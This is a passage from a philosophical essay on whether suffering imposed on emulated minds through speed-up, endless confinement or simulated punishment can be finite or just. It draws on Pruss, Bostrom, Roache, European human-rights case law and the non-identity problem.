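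The pain might fade because people get used to things. In *Eternal Conscious Torment, Degrees of Suffering, and Infinite Punishment*, Wartick suggests this in a discussion with a reader, who reasonably asks whether any research supports it for intense experiences. Even if the copy did adapt, an operator able to edit it could undo the adaptation.

### A clock that keeps slowing down

In Pruss's second argument, the pain stays at full strength but subjective time slows down. A woman in hell experiences one year of subjective time during the first year, half a year during the second, a quarter during the third, and so on. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, she suffers forever, but her suffering never adds up to more than two subjective years. Pruss finds it odd that her future is subjectively short, as if her life were about to end, although she will always exist.

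In Cain's version, which uses relativity, a man with a headache travels ever closer to the speed of light, so his watch advances an hour during the first day on Earth, half an hour during the second, a quarter of an hour during the third, and so on. Over the whole of history, his headache lasts two hours by his watch. Cain prefers this example to the fading headache because a fading pain eventually becomes too slight to prevent happiness, while the traveller's pain stays equally strong.

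An operator could slow the copy down without a spaceship, by turning the dial that Matt uses on Greta's copy the other way. But Pruss noticed that the argument fails if experience comes in separate pieces, because a finite number of pieces can't fill an eternity. Digital computers work in steps. If a step covers a thousandth of a second of the copy's life, two subjective years contain about 63 billion steps. By the thirty-sixth year on the wall clock, the machine is taking less than one step a year. Soon afterwards it completes its last step, and the copy's two-year confinement is followed by a permanent pause.

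When Pruss returned to the idea in *Another model of hell worth thinking about?* (2014), a reader objected that the punishment would still be unjust. The reader imagined a guard who beats a prisoner forever while a machine gradually slows the prisoner's mind. The prisoner might feel that he had received only what he deserved, but the guard would have given him infinitely more. Pruss replied that pain is only as bad as it feels, and that in a proper comparison the blows would slow down too. If the guard lands 100 on the first day, 50 on the second and so on, the total over eternity is only 200. The reader accepted this. Pruss also wondered whether losing normal mental speed might itself be a harm, and answered that a loss is a harm only if the person was owed what they lost.

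### Whether a faster copy suffers more

The slowing clock helps only if subjective time is the right way to measure suffering, and the claim that Joe's copy serves 1.44 million years a day depends on the same assumption. In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience*, Mogensen argues that we shouldn't be confident in this assumption and that clock time may matter instead.

Mogensen first asks what it means for time to feel slow. It can't just be a belief about how much time has passed, because a five-minute pain isn't any worse for someone who thinks it lasted six. On one theory, an event feels longer when more conscious thought accompanies it, but the speed of someone's thoughts doesn't seem to make a pain worse in itself. On another, experience is divided into frames, like a film, and an event feels longer when it contains more of them. Mogensen sees only one plausible reason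 why more frames would make a pain worse. If each frame is a short burst of pain followed by a gap, packing the bursts closer together fills more of the clock time with pain.

Mogensen argues that a longer pain can be worse even when, in one sense, nobody could tell it from a shorter one. The example is a one-second pain and a two-second pain that feel exactly alike at every instant. We can pair each instant *t* of the first with the instant 2*t* of the second, and no pair will differ, yet the two-second pain is surely worse. Mogensen is answering the many people who argue that running the same simulation at a different speed can't be better or worse for the people inside, because they can't tell.

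If he's right, the slowed woman's suffering is infinite after all, and Joe's copy has suffered for only one day when the officer's first day ends. The second result is hard to accept, because at the officer's setting the copy lives through a year in 0.06 seconds. The copy has a year of thoughts, hears the song for a year, and could remember it as a year, but on this view that year would be no worse than an equally intense pain lasting 0.06 seconds in an ordinary person.

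Some readers defended subjective time in the discussion of Mogensen's *Welfare and Felt Duration*. One argued that if two brains go through identical physical events, one of them twice as fast and for half as long, any plausible theory should count their experiences as equally good or bad. Another pointed out that lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the wait between operations without slowing the signals inside it, and argued that a wait in which nothing happens should matter no more than a period of unconsciousness. This second reply is good because it fits Mogensen's own account of frames and gaps, but it can't cover every case, since a speed-up of 526 million times would need faster signals as well as shorter waits.

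The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists the choice between the two measures as an open question. Mogensen gives a probability of 10 to 30 per cent that animals differ in their rate of experience in a morally relevant way, and he stresses that his view isn't very stable. Subjective time still looks like the better measure for a copy that thinks, remembers and waits, but the figure of 1.44 million years a day is not an established amount of harm.

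### Endless time inside a finite period

If the operator ran each subjective year in half the clock time of the one before, starting with one year, the copy would live through infinitely many years in two years on the clock. A reader of Pruss's 2014 post imagined asking an immortal woman with a perfect memory about such an experience after it had ended. She could describe any date in it, however remote, even though she had lived through an eternity. Pruss found her state very strange but not contradictory. He thought her past would feel as if it had happened to a stranger. He was more doubtful that any event could have an infinite chain of causes, as her first answer would.

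Real hardware would reach its limits well before that. By the thirtieth subjective year, the copy would be running about 537 million times faster than normal, slightly above the officer's setting. A simulated thousandth of a second would then take about two trillionths of a second, in which light travels roughly half a millimetre. If all the parts of the machine had to exchange signals that often, it would have to fit inside that distance. By the seventieth year, light would travel less than the width of a proton in the time each simulated millisecond took. Each step also gives off heat, so the power needed would double with every subjective year. An operator can therefore make a confinement enormously long by speeding it up, but can't run an endless one to completion.

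### When nobody knows the date of the end

A copy whose owner has lost control of it may stay confined until the machine running it stops. If the machine has a 1 per cent chance of stopping each year, the expected confinement is 1/0.01, or 100 years. Half of such machines would stop within 69 years, and about 1 in 150 would still be running after 500.

The yearly chance might fall over time, because a machine that has already run for a century probably has a reliable power supply and nobody trying to switch it off. Suppose that the rate of shutdown is *a*/(1 + *t*) per year:

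chance of still running after *t* years = 1/(1 + *t*)^*a*

This shrinks to zero for any positive *a*, so the machine is certain to stop eventually. The expected stay is the area under that curve, which is 1/(*a* − 1) years if *a* is more than 1 and infinite if *a* is 1 or less.

| Value of *a* | Half have stopped after | Still running after 99 years | Expected stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 1 in 10,000 | 1 year |
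| 1.01 | 1 year | just under 1 in 100 | 100 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 in 100 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 3 years | 1 in 10 | infinite |

When *a* is 1, the calculation is the same as for the pain that falls as 1/(1 + *t*), except that the chance of still running replaces the intensity. Every stay is finite and most are short, but the rare long ones are long enough to make the average infinite.

Not knowing the shutdown rate can have the same effect. Suppose the yearly rate is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2 per cent. The average rate is 1 per cent, as in the first example, but the expected stay is infinite because rates very close to zero imply such long stays. A company that promised customers an average failure rate of 1 per cent would therefore tell them little about how long a stranded copy might last. How much weight to give such remote possibilities is a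 separate question about risk.

### A machine that runs out of new states

A computer with *n* bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ different states. If nothing reaches it from outside and each state determines the next, it must return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps and then repeat the same cycle forever. If the copy and its house both run on this machine, the copy will eventually live through the same stretch of life again and again. It can't notice the repetition, because a memory of the previous round would make the state different.

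The wait before the machine repeats a state could be extremely long. Three hundred bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and an emulation would need vastly more bits. But the machine might fall into a shorter cycle, or an operator could create one by repeatedly restoring a saved file. Random noise from outside could prevent exact repetition altogether.

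In principle, though, the cycle affects Pruss's first argument. If the copy's suffering depends only on the state of the machine, it can't fade smoothly forever, because it has only finitely many possible levels. Once the cycle begins, each round either adds the same amount of suffering or contains none, in which case the suffering has ended. So for a digital copy on a closed machine, neither fading pain nor a slowing clock can make endless suffering finite in total. The total is unbounded unless repeating an experience adds nothing to it.

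*Duplicating the Universe* (2015) sets out four views about repetition, using the example of an immortal who repeats the same cycle of pleasures without remembering it. On the summative view, a second round is worth as much as the first, while on the indifference view it adds nothing. On a third view, each later round adds less value than the one before. On a fourth, repetition makes every round less valuable, so it is better to do things once.

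The last two suit pleasures and achievements better than pain. Being the first person on the Moon is special partly because nobody can do it again, but a toothache doesn't matter more for being unique. If repetition also made suffering matter less, a torturer could make the first session less bad by holding another. Even if each round counted less than the one before, the total might not be finite. If each round counted half as much as the previous one, all of them together would count as much as two rounds at full weight. But if the *n*th round counted 1/*n* as much as the first, the total would grow without limit, as it does for the pain that falls as 1/(1 + *t*).

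A reader of the post raised a more awkward consequence of the indifference view. If an exact repetition adds nothing but a nearly exact one counts in full, a tiny difference matters enormously. An operator could make endless torture no worse than a single round by ensuring that every snowflake outside the house fell in the same place each time. One misplaced snowflake would then add another full round of suffering. The post's author replies that this puts pressure on us either to count exact repetitions too or to discount approximate ones, which leaves the problem of how approximate they may be.

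*Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006) makes the most detailed case for counting exact repetitions. Bostrom considers two brains in identical states. According to *Duplication*, there are two streams of experience, and according to *Unification* there is only one. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, so there would be no moral reason not to do it, at least as far as pain is concerned. Bostrom also thinks it quite likely that the universe is infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain would occur somewhere, whatever we did. Unification would then imply that nobody could ever cause any pain.

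Bostrom is writing about separate brains, but part of his argument also applies to one machine repeating itself. He finds it odd to suppose that whether your brain produces experience could depend on a brain that existed millions of years ago. It would be just as odd if the copy's tenth round produced no pain because of what the same machine had done in the first nine. The machine performs the whole calculation each time rather than playing back a recording.

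Arnold Zuboff was the only defender of Unification Bostrom could find. He imagined surgeons exchanging two identical brains across an operating table, one small piece at a time. If you start as one of them, you never cross the table at any particular point, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concluded that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there were two streams throughout, whichever of them we call "you". His own ethical argument isn't conclusive either. It would be dreadful if copying pain were harmless, but that doesn't show that a second stream exists. He grants that someone who accepted Unification could look for another way to avoid the bad consequences, though he thinks it would be less natural. On balance, repetition probably does add harm even though the copy can't notice it, since forgetting an earlier pain doesn't usually make a present one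 hurt less.

Bostrom argues that if experiences can exist in duplicate, they can also exist in fractions. He considers a computer whose components sometimes give the wrong output but which, by luck, completes a run without error. As the components become less reliable, the machine gradually goes from running the program to imitating it by chance. Bostrom suggests that the amount of experience also falls gradually, perhaps to 0.85 of a mind, although the pain feels no different. Conversely, splitting every wire of a computer lengthwise with insulation would turn one stream of experience into two. The harm in a confinement would then depend on the intensity, duration and quantity of experience, and the copy could not detect a change in quantity.

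### Comparing two endless sentences

Wartick argues against theologians who say that hell has degrees of punishment. He imagines that Jill suffers a thousandth as much as Stalin at every moment. Both suffer forever, so both totals are infinite, and in his view they are punished equally. In *Hell as everlasting and finite?*, Tyrel, a Catholic forum contributor, makes a similar point with two moons, one of which orbits its planet twice as fast as the other. Over infinite time both complete the same infinite number of orbits, because we can pair each orbit of one with an orbit of the other. Tyrel takes this as a reason to prefer Pruss's model, in which the totals are finite and can match what each person deserves.

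The two fates need not be equally bad just because their totals have the same infinite size. If Jill suffers 1 unit a year and Stalin suffers 1,000, his running total is 999 units higher than hers after one year and 999,000 higher after a thousand, and the gap keeps growing. We can call one endless sentence worse than another if, from some date onwards, its running total is always higher. Almost anyone would choose Jill's place over Stalin's, and this rule explains why they would be right.

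The rule can't rank every pair. Suppose two prisoners suffer equally in alternate years, one in odd years and the other in even years. The first total moves ahead after each odd year and the second catches up a year later, so neither stays higher. With emulations, the running totals also depend on the clock used. Suppose two copies live in identical houses, but one runs a thousand times faster. On any given date the fast copy has suffered a thousand times as much, but after the same number of subjective years they have suffered equally. For an operator deciding which machine to switch off first, comparing by date is the sensible choice, since each day of delay adds a thousand times as much suffering on the fast one (assuming that subjective time counts).

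### Whether a finite total would be enough

If an operator could somehow guarantee that the total suffering was finite, that would answer the objection that endless confinement always exceeds a finite amount of deserved suffering. The operator would still have to show that the total was no more than the prisoner deserved. An innocent copy deserves no suffering, so even 144 units would be too much.

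An endless confinement could be limited to the subjective time a person deserves. If a murderer deserves twenty years, an operator could run his copy at ten times normal speed for the first year and halve the speed each year after that, so that the subjective sentence approached twenty years but never exceeded it. Cain considers whether a punishment like this could still be unjust merely because it never ends. He imagines that God confronts a wicked man with the truth about his life, in an experience that is brief for the man but lasts forever. The man can't reform because he has no time left to do so. Cain doesn't find this clearly unjust or even unloving, though he admits he doesn't see such matters clearly. He suggests that God might be respecting the man's intelligence by letting him see the truth, and that the man might prefer this existence to none.

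An operator would have a harder time defending it, because in practice the copy would serve its twenty years and then stop, which amounts to an execution after a full prison term. Cain would probably say that a loss can be endless without being unjust. In his example, Judas forfeits a permanent position of leadership in heaven and never regains it, even after God forgives him. The copy's case is different because a prisoner who has served his sentence is owed his release, while nobody is owed a position in heaven.

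Fading pain has the same problem. On the exponential curve, the copy suffers about a hundredth of a unit a year after a century, which hardly anyone would call torture. But it still has no freedom or company, and each year of confinement adds to that loss. If the loss counts as harm even when it doesn't hurt, the total harm is unbounded although the total suffering is not. The copy also does all but about 0.14 of its 144 units of suffering in the first hundred years, so an operator who wanted it to suffer would have almost no reason to keep the machine running after that.

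## Whether the state could justly punish by simulation

Even if a copy is guilty and its sentence is no longer than it deserves, a state would still need a reason to carry the sentence out, because punishment costs money and hurts someone. The usual reasons are to deter other people, to keep a dangerous person away from the public, to reform the offender, and to give the offender the punishment they deserve (*retribution*).

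### Longer sentences through technology

Roache started from retribution in her 2013 blog post *Enhanced punishment*. She wrote it on the day a British court gave life sentences, with a minimum of thirty years, to the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old whom they had starved, beaten and killed. Roache called the punishment almost "laughably inadequate", because the prison would feed them, treat their illnesses and hear their complaints, none of which they had done for Daniel. She wondered whether technology could make such punishments more severe without making them inhumane.

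Her post considers four possibilities. Doctors might extend prisoners' lives so that a life sentence lasted for centuries. Prisons might use drugs or surroundings that make time seem to pass more slowly. Robots might replace human guards, which would remove one reason to keep inmates fairly content, the guards' safety. A state might also upload a convict and speed him up. At a million times normal speed, a thousand years would pass in about 8.8 hours (her post gives eight and a half, a figure she took from Bostrom). A few more hours would allow several centuries of treatment. The state could then return him to a body or exile him to a simulated world, all on the same day.

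Readers pointed out that thirty years was only the minimum before parole, and that British judges can also impose a *whole life order*, which allows no parole. In the comments, Owen Schaefer objected that most prisoners prefer a life sentence to execution, so extra centuries of life might benefit them. To be sure of harming them, the state would have to make those centuries worse than death, which he thought would be psychological torture. Roache replied that she didn't condone making anyone's life that bad. She made the point about leniency herself in a 2014 interview with the magazine Aeon, which Afflictor excerpted.

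After the interview, newspapers presented Roache as an advocate of these punishments, and some described her as a scientist developing them. In *The future of punishment*, she explained that she endorsed none of them, and she conceded in the comments that her first post had been unusually emotional. She was writing a paper on punishment and technology with Sandberg and Hannah Maslen. Many of its questions were less dramatic, such as whether a prison may surgically remove phones if people come to have them implanted under their skin. The Next Web's *Life-extending tech will force us to rethink punishment* (2018) reported that the paper was still unfinished.

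Ari Schulman, writing in The New Atlantis, was not persuaded. He thought that someone who describes a terrible punishment and gives many reasons for it but hardly any against it is promoting it, even if she calls this exploring an idea. That is a fair criticism of the first post. But Roache also asked why retributivists shouldn't welcome a technology that could make the punishment fit the worst crimes, and her motives don't affect that question. The American Conservative's *Solitary Confinement's Horrors Laid Bare for Eternity* used the idea to criticise solitary confinement. In another part of the interview, reprinted by Gizmodo Australia, Roache asked whether we consider imprisonment humane only because we are used to it.

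### Deterrence and belief

In Iain M. Banks's science fiction novel *Surface Detail* (2010), some civilisations record the minds of their dead and punish some of them in virtual hells. Defenders argue that fear of the hells makes the living behave better. Two academics enter their own species' hell to bring back evidence of what happens there, and only one gets out.

If the purpose is to frighten the living, what counts is what the living believe. For somebody considering a crime, we could roughly write:

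deterrent effect = chance of capture × chance that the hell is real × suffering in it × concern for the copy

Every term in the formula is the potential criminal's own estimate, so the deterrent effect doesn't depend on what the computer is actually doing. If the state used actors, or a program that produced screams but had no feelings, and everybody believed the punishment was real, the deterrent effect would be the same and nobody would suffer. Roache warns that a state interested only in consequences might frame innocent people and punish them publicly. Faking the punishment would also deceive the public, but it would have no victims.

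The last term also limits how well a real hell could deter people. A man who expects to wake up as the copy should fear its suffering as his own. If he thinks the copy will be somebody else and doesn't care what happens to it, the threat won't deter him. In Banks's hells, the original is dead, so the recording is the only future he could have. But Joe is alive in a cell, and other murderers might expect to end up in his position rather than his copy's. An operator might lengthen the sentence to compensate, but few people can imagine the difference between a thousand years and a million, so all the extra suffering would barely make the threat more frightening.

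The best reply to the idea of faking a hell is that the fake would not stay secret. Programmers and officials would have to lie for decades. Investigators like Banks's academics might get in and report that nobody was there, and people would then stop fearing the hell and might stop trusting the courts. A secret real hell would be even less useful, because people can't fear a punishment they have never heard of. So a state that wanted deterrence might have to run real copies and let outsiders inspect them.

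A visitor inspecting the simulation couldn't tell by looking whether the copies felt anything. Experts could examine the program and confirm that it was a genuine emulation, but this would frighten only people who already believed that emulations are conscious. The state could also pause the copies between inspections unless the inspectors came unannounced. Real suffering would therefore deter better than pretence only if the public trusted the inspectors, believed that copies can suffer and cared what happened to their own copies.

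Even then, the state would be tormenting some people to make a threat more convincing to others. It could imprison the originals instead, which everybody believes is a real punishment and most people fear. To justify punishing the copy as well, the state would have to show that doing so deters crimes that imprisoning the original does not.

Punishment may also reassure the public. Roache told The Next Web that if people didn't see criminals being punished, they might take revenge themselves. A reader of her 2014 clarification cited the sociologist Émile Durkheim's view that punishment holds a society together by showing what its members will not accept. These benefits depend on what the public sees and believes, so they too give the state little reason to make a copy suffer out of sight.

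### Public safety and reform

A copy that isn't running can't hurt anyone, so if the police only want to protect the public from Joe's copy, they can store the file without running it.

This answer is harder to accept if the scan destroyed Joe's brain, because the file might then be all that remains of him, and never running it might amount to killing him. But that is a reason to run the copy somewhere pleasant with no connection to the outside world, which would keep the public just as safe. The police could guard the file to stop anyone from stealing it and releasing the copy, and tormenting the copy wouldn't help. In the discussion of Luke Davies's reply to Roache, *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment* on Practical Ethics, Sandberg wrote more generally that keeping people away from potential victims and reforming them are both plausible reasons to punish, but that neither benefits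 from extra suffering.

Reform looks more promising, because a fast computer could run years of treatment in little time. At a million times normal speed, twenty years of treatment would take about ten and a half minutes outside the simulation. Roache suggests that a sentence lasting centuries might reform people we now consider hopeless, such as an elderly psychopathic serial killer, but she also asks whether it would be fair to hold someone for hundreds of years on the off-chance that it worked.

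But a state wants to reform prisoners mainly so that they can live among other people again, so someone must eventually decide whether the treatment has worked. If the confinement is endless, nobody ever makes that decision. Becoming a better person is worthwhile even for someone who will never leave, just as a dying man may be glad to have repented, but once the prisoner has repented, reform gives the state no reason to keep him for another thousand years. An empty house is also a poor place to learn to treat people decently. And reforming the copy would not change Joe unless technicians could somehow transfer the changes to his brain.

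### Retribution within humane limits

Retribution is the only one of these aims for which the copy's suffering might itself be the purpose, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* notes that some theorists consider it a distortion to say that punishment is intended to inflict pain as such. Roache mentions newer theories on which retributive punishment conveys society's condemnation to the criminal. This requires the copy to understand what the punishment means, and playing the same song to Joe's copy thousands of times is unlikely to tell it anything new about the killing.

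Even if the purpose of punishment is to make the criminal suffer, retribution can't justify more suffering than the wrong deserves, so it supports a limited sentence at most. To Roache, humane prisons seem to punish the worst crimes less than they deserve. She thinks nobody would choose Daniel's fate over thirty years in prison, so the sentence doesn't match what his killers did to him.

David Wallace answered this well in the comments on Roache's first post. He argued that whips, racks and starvation diets could close the gap today. Britain doesn't use them because it considers it wrong for the state to inflict so much suffering, even on people who have inflicted as much on others. So it has already rejected the idea that a punishment must match the suffering in the crime. New technology is unnecessary for people who still accept that idea and irrelevant to everyone else. Roache replied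 that there might be room for punishments harsher than today's prisons but not yet inhumane.

A greatly speeded-up sentence is unlikely to fit there. Davies argued that if a drug speeded up a prisoner's mind, events outside would be too slow for him and he would be left alone with his thoughts, which Davies regarded as psychological torture. A simulated prison could run at the same speed as the copy and provide books, work and company, but Davies thought that a thousand years of simulated hard labour would also do severe psychological damage. Sandberg was less certain, because people adapt and can find hope in small things. We have no evidence about how a human mind would cope with a thousand years of anything. The speed would also cut the copy off from everyone outside, since at a million times normal speed an hour's visit would last 114 years for him.

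A better argument for simulated punishment would be that its speed could make punishment kinder. Roache finds it horrifying that people can enter prison when very young and never leave alive. She thinks both prisoners and society would be better off if a state could achieve the aims of punishment humanely in a short time. As an example, she tentatively suggests a drug that makes criminals feel intense empathy and remorse, which would be unpleasant enough to count as a deprivation comparable to prison.

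A humane simulated sentence might work in a similar way. A convict who deserves twenty years could serve them in a decent virtual prison with other emulated inmates, then return to his body ten and a half minutes later. His children would still be children, though he would have to get to know them again. Some retributivists might find this too lenient, because much of what makes prison bad is that it uses up part of the only life a person has, and this sentence would add twenty years to his. If people could go into a computer and come out again, it would be hard to object to such a sentence just because it was simulated. But Joe's copy has no fixed end to his sentence, no decent conditions, and no way to return to Joe's body, which Joe still occupies.

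### Torture and lawful sanctions

The United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) defines torture as severe physical or mental suffering that someone intentionally inflicts for a purpose such as punishment, intimidation or obtaining a confession. The definition applies only if a public official inflicts the suffering, instigates it or acquiesces in it. Under the convention, no exceptional circumstances can justify torture, but the definition excludes suffering "arising only from, inherent in or incidental to lawful sanctions".

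A government might therefore pass a law making simulated confinement a punishment and then argue that the suffering was incidental to a lawful sanction. If passing a law were enough, however, a government could legalise the rack in the same way, and the treaty would forbid only torture that states had not authorised. It makes more sense to read "lawful" as also requiring the sanction to meet international standards. The exception would then cover the ordinary misery of losing one's freedom, but not a song that an officer plays for a million years to make someone suffer.

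The European Convention on Human Rights has no such exception. Its Article 3 forbids torture and inhuman or degrading punishment, and judges have used it to limit life sentences.

### Life sentences and the prospect of release

In *Vinter and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights heard a case brought by three men serving whole life orders, whom a minister could release only on compassionate grounds, such as terminal illness. According to the court's press release, *Whole life orders should include the possibility of review* (2013), the judges found a violation of Article 3 by 16 votes to one. They held that a life sentence must allow both a prospect of release and a review of whether there is still good reason to hold the prisoner.

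One of their reasons was that the case for holding someone can change. A man who was dangerous at 30 may be harmless at 60, and the state can't discover this without reviewing his case. Without a review, he also has no way to atone for his crime, however much he improves. The judges added that under such a punishment, "the longer the prisoner lives, the longer his sentence". *Aging Out of Criminal Justice* makes a similar point about people who live to a hundred. The point applies even more strongly to a copy, which has no natural lifespan.

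*Vinter* still allows a state to impose a life sentence and to hold a prisoner for as long as he remains dangerous. The state can also decide when to hold the review, although the judges saw clear international support for a first review within 25 years. One of them, Ann Power-Forde, said the judgment gives prisoners a "right to hope", according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *European Court of Human Rights rules that irreducible life sentences violate human dignity*.

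*Case of Antonov v. Estonia* (2026) lists several later decisions on how long a prisoner may have to wait:

| Case | Earliest review or commutation | Decision under Article 3 |
|---|---|---|
| *Bodein v. France* (2014) | 26 years after the sentence | no violation |
| *T.P. and A.T. v. Hungary* (2016) | after 40 years | violation |
| *Medvid v. Ukraine* (2024) | after 15 years | the court approved the new procedure |
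| *Antonov v. Estonia* (2026) | 50 years after the sentence | violation |

Andrei Antonov had been in prison since 1994 and began a life sentence in 1996. In 2021 an Estonian court gave him another fifteen months for injuring a fellow prisoner. Under Estonian law, this restarted the 25-year wait for his first review, postponing it to 2046. The European judges agreed that his own crimes had caused the delay, but they objected to an automatic rule that ignored how serious the new offence was and how long he had already served. Two judges dissented because they thought Estonia was entitled to have the rule. Defenders of hell who say that new sins extend the sentence would face the same objection if every new sin, however small, restarted it.

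Compassionate release isn't enough either. *Life imprisonment* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights' summary of its cases, includes a 2014 judgment about Abdullah Öcalan, the founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. Turkey's president could free prisoners who were old or ill, but the court held that this did not amount to a prospect of release. A copy would have even less chance of release on these grounds, since software needn't age or fall ill.

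*Can states throw away the key* criticises these decisions by the European court and Canada's Supreme Court, partly for giving rehabilitation more importance than other reasons for imprisonment. It prefers the ruling of New Zealand's High Court, which found that a life sentence without any prospect of release was not cruel, degrading or disproportionately severe. But a life sentence ends when the prisoner dies, so accepting it doesn't commit anyone to accepting a sentence of a million years.

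The European protection is also weaker in extradition cases. In *Sanchez-Sanchez v. the United Kingdom* (2022), the court applied a less strict test when the person may face life without parole in the receiving country. A government that wanted to avoid the stricter test might find it easier to send a copied mind abroad as a file than to extradite a prisoner.

### Applying the rules to a copy

If Article 3 did protect copies, a court would have to decide whether the 25 years meant clock time or subjective time. The choice makes an enormous difference:

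| Speed of the copy | 25 subjective years pass in | 25 years on the clock last, for the copy | A one-day hearing lasts, for the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times normal | 3 months | 2,500 years | 100 days |
| 1 million times | 13 minutes | 25 million years | about 2,700 years |
| The officer's setting | 1.5 seconds | about 13 billion years | 1.44 million years |

The court's reasons concern how a prisoner changes and whether he can still hope, so subjective time is the natural choice. The operator would then have to slow or pause the copy for every review, because otherwise the prisoner would wait for centuries while the judges deliberated. The dissenting judge in *Vinter*, Mark Villiger, denied that a prisoner could complain about such a sentence as soon as he received it. The majority held that the prisoner could, and that he was entitled to know from the start what he must do to be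 considered for release and when. A copy at the officer's setting would need that rule, because it would serve thousands more years before anyone had read a later complaint.

Neither treaty mentions emulations, so it is uncertain whether either protects a copy. The preamble of the United Nations convention refers to the rights of "all members of the human family" and derives them from the dignity of "the human person". One judge could decide that software is not a member of the human family. Another could answer that the copy has a human being's memories and character, and that it would be perverse to let a state avoid the ban on torture by changing what its victim is made of. A legislature that permitted human emulation would therefore need to specify which protections the copies had.

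If a court accepted that the copy was a person, it might not have to decide whether he was also Joe. The United Nations definition of torture covers punishing someone for an act that "he or a third person has committed", so it applies whether the copy is the murderer or only remembers being him. Joe has some protection even if his copy has none. If the police threatened to torment the copy forever unless Joe confessed, and the threat caused Joe severe mental suffering, they could be guilty of torturing Joe before they started the simulation.

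## Copying someone who has done nothing wrong

Operators might have better reasons for using an innocent copy than Greta's wish for good toast. A hospital could test a treatment on copies of a volunteer, a company could copy its best engineer a thousand times, and a government could run copies of its citizens to predict their reaction to a new tax. The operator has to argue either that making these copies doesn't wrong them, or that the benefit to others outweighs the wrong.

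### People made by accident

Some operators might create people without meaning to. Nick Bostrom uses the term *mind crime* for harm that a computer system does to conscious beings inside its own computations. Arbital's *Mindcrime* gives the example of an AI system trying to predict a man named Fred. The system tests thousands or millions of hypotheses about him, each of which is a working model of a man. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be a person, even if it isn't Fred. If Fred may be unhappy, some of the models may be unhappy too. The system stops running a model when new evidence counts against it, and Arbital describes stopping and erasing a conscious program as murder. An operator who had only asked what Fred wanted for his birthday would not know that any of this had happened. A million models that each ran for one subjective hour would live through about 114 years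 in total.

Predicting people doesn't always require anything so detailed. In *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), another of Iain M. Banks's novels, civilisations forecast the behaviour of most populations using only the right equations. For a few questions they have to simulate individuals with personalities, and Banks calls the resulting moral difficulty the Simming Problem. In a passage posted online as *Relevant excerpt from Ian Banks new Culture novel, The Hydrogen Sonata*, he suggests that simulated people could not react convincingly unless they also hoped, suffered and loved. This seems too general, because a chatbot trained on text can imitate a grieving man fairly well. But an operator who wants to know how Fred would behave in a situation nobody has recorded may need something closer to an emulation.

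The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a safeguard called a *nonperson predicate*, which labels each program either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It may label any number of harmless programs "don't know", but it must never label a person "definitely not a person". A test that labeled every program "don't know" would satisfy this rule, but it would never clear any model to run. A useful test would have to clear some fairly detailed models of people, and it is hard to see how anyone could write one without knowing which computations are conscious.

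A programmer who runs the models without having heard of this problem is hardly a torturer, but someone who knows about it and runs them anyway is reckless, much like a builder who floods a cellar without checking whether anyone is inside.

### A life the copy would not otherwise have had

An operator who makes copies deliberately can't plead ignorance, but can argue as follows:

1. An act wrongs someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
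2. If the operator hadn't wanted a worker, this copy would never have existed.
3. Someone whose life is worth living is no worse off than if they had never existed.
4. Therefore, making a copy to work doesn't wrong it, provided its life is worth living.

Arguments of this kind lead to what Parfit called the *non-identity problem*. In one of his examples, a fourteen-year-old girl has a baby and, because she is so young, gives it a bad start in life. Most people think she should have waited. But if she had waited, she would have had a different child, and the child she did have is glad to be alive, so it is hard to say whom she has wronged. Parfit suggested that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anybody. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who could have lived instead.

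The second premise is less secure for copies than for babies, because a baby has no earlier life to lose, while Greta's copy remembers having a body and a home. If psychological continuity is what matters in survival, the copy went to be scanned and woke up having to run a kitchen, so she is much worse off than if the scan had never happened. The operator can answer that the copy is a new person, but then she never agreed to any of this.

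Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss a blunter version, the objection from existential debt. Suppose you build a robot with a human-like mind for $1,000, and it costs $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, you decide to stop maintaining it and spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. The robot protests, and you tell it to be grateful for the time it has had, since it owes you its life. Some people defend eating humanely raised meat in a similar way, arguing that the rancher would never have bred the steer except to kill it, so the steer could not have had its happy life without being killed.

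Schwitzgebel and Garza aren't sure whether this works for the steer, but they reject it for the robot. They compare the robot's owner to Ana and Vijay, a couple whose son lives happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday, the couple decide they would rather buy a boat than keep paying for him, and since nobody else can easily take him in, they kill him painlessly. They would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen.

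Ana and Vijay plainly commit murder, and the four-step argument doesn't excuse it, because they made two choices. The alternative to having their son was that he would never exist, but the alternative to killing him was that he would grow up. An operator who has already started a copy faces the second kind of choice. He can't defend mistreating it tomorrow by saying that it would not otherwise have existed, because it already exists. Combining the two choices, by writing software that starts the copy and later harms it automatically, wouldn't excuse him either, because a couple who planned before conception to kill their child at nine would be no better than Ana and Vijay.

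Schwitzgebel and Garza think that makers owe more to their creations than to strangers, just as parents owe more to their children. Someone who runs a simulated world has even more control than a parent, because they can adjust the inhabitants' moods, cause disasters and go back to an earlier saved state. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that such a person probably has a god's obligation to prevent needless suffering. Gualeni (2021), in *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, also compares developers with parents, and notes that developers make decisions about both the artificial being and the world it lives in.

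There are also reasons to doubt the first premise. In an example by the philosopher James Woodward, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes. The refusal saves his life, but the airline still wrongs him. Similarly, an operator might violate a copy's right not to be enslaved even if the copy is better off than it would have been without the operator. A defender could answer that a copy who was glad to exist would waive this right. Some copies might, but the operator would have to ask them and accept a refusal.

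Exploitation often benefits its victim too. If a boat owner demands a drowning man's house in return for a rope, the man is better off paying, but the owner has still taken unfair advantage of him. Unlike the boat owner, an operator who makes a copy that depends on him for everything, and then sets the terms on which it may keep running, has created the need he exploits.

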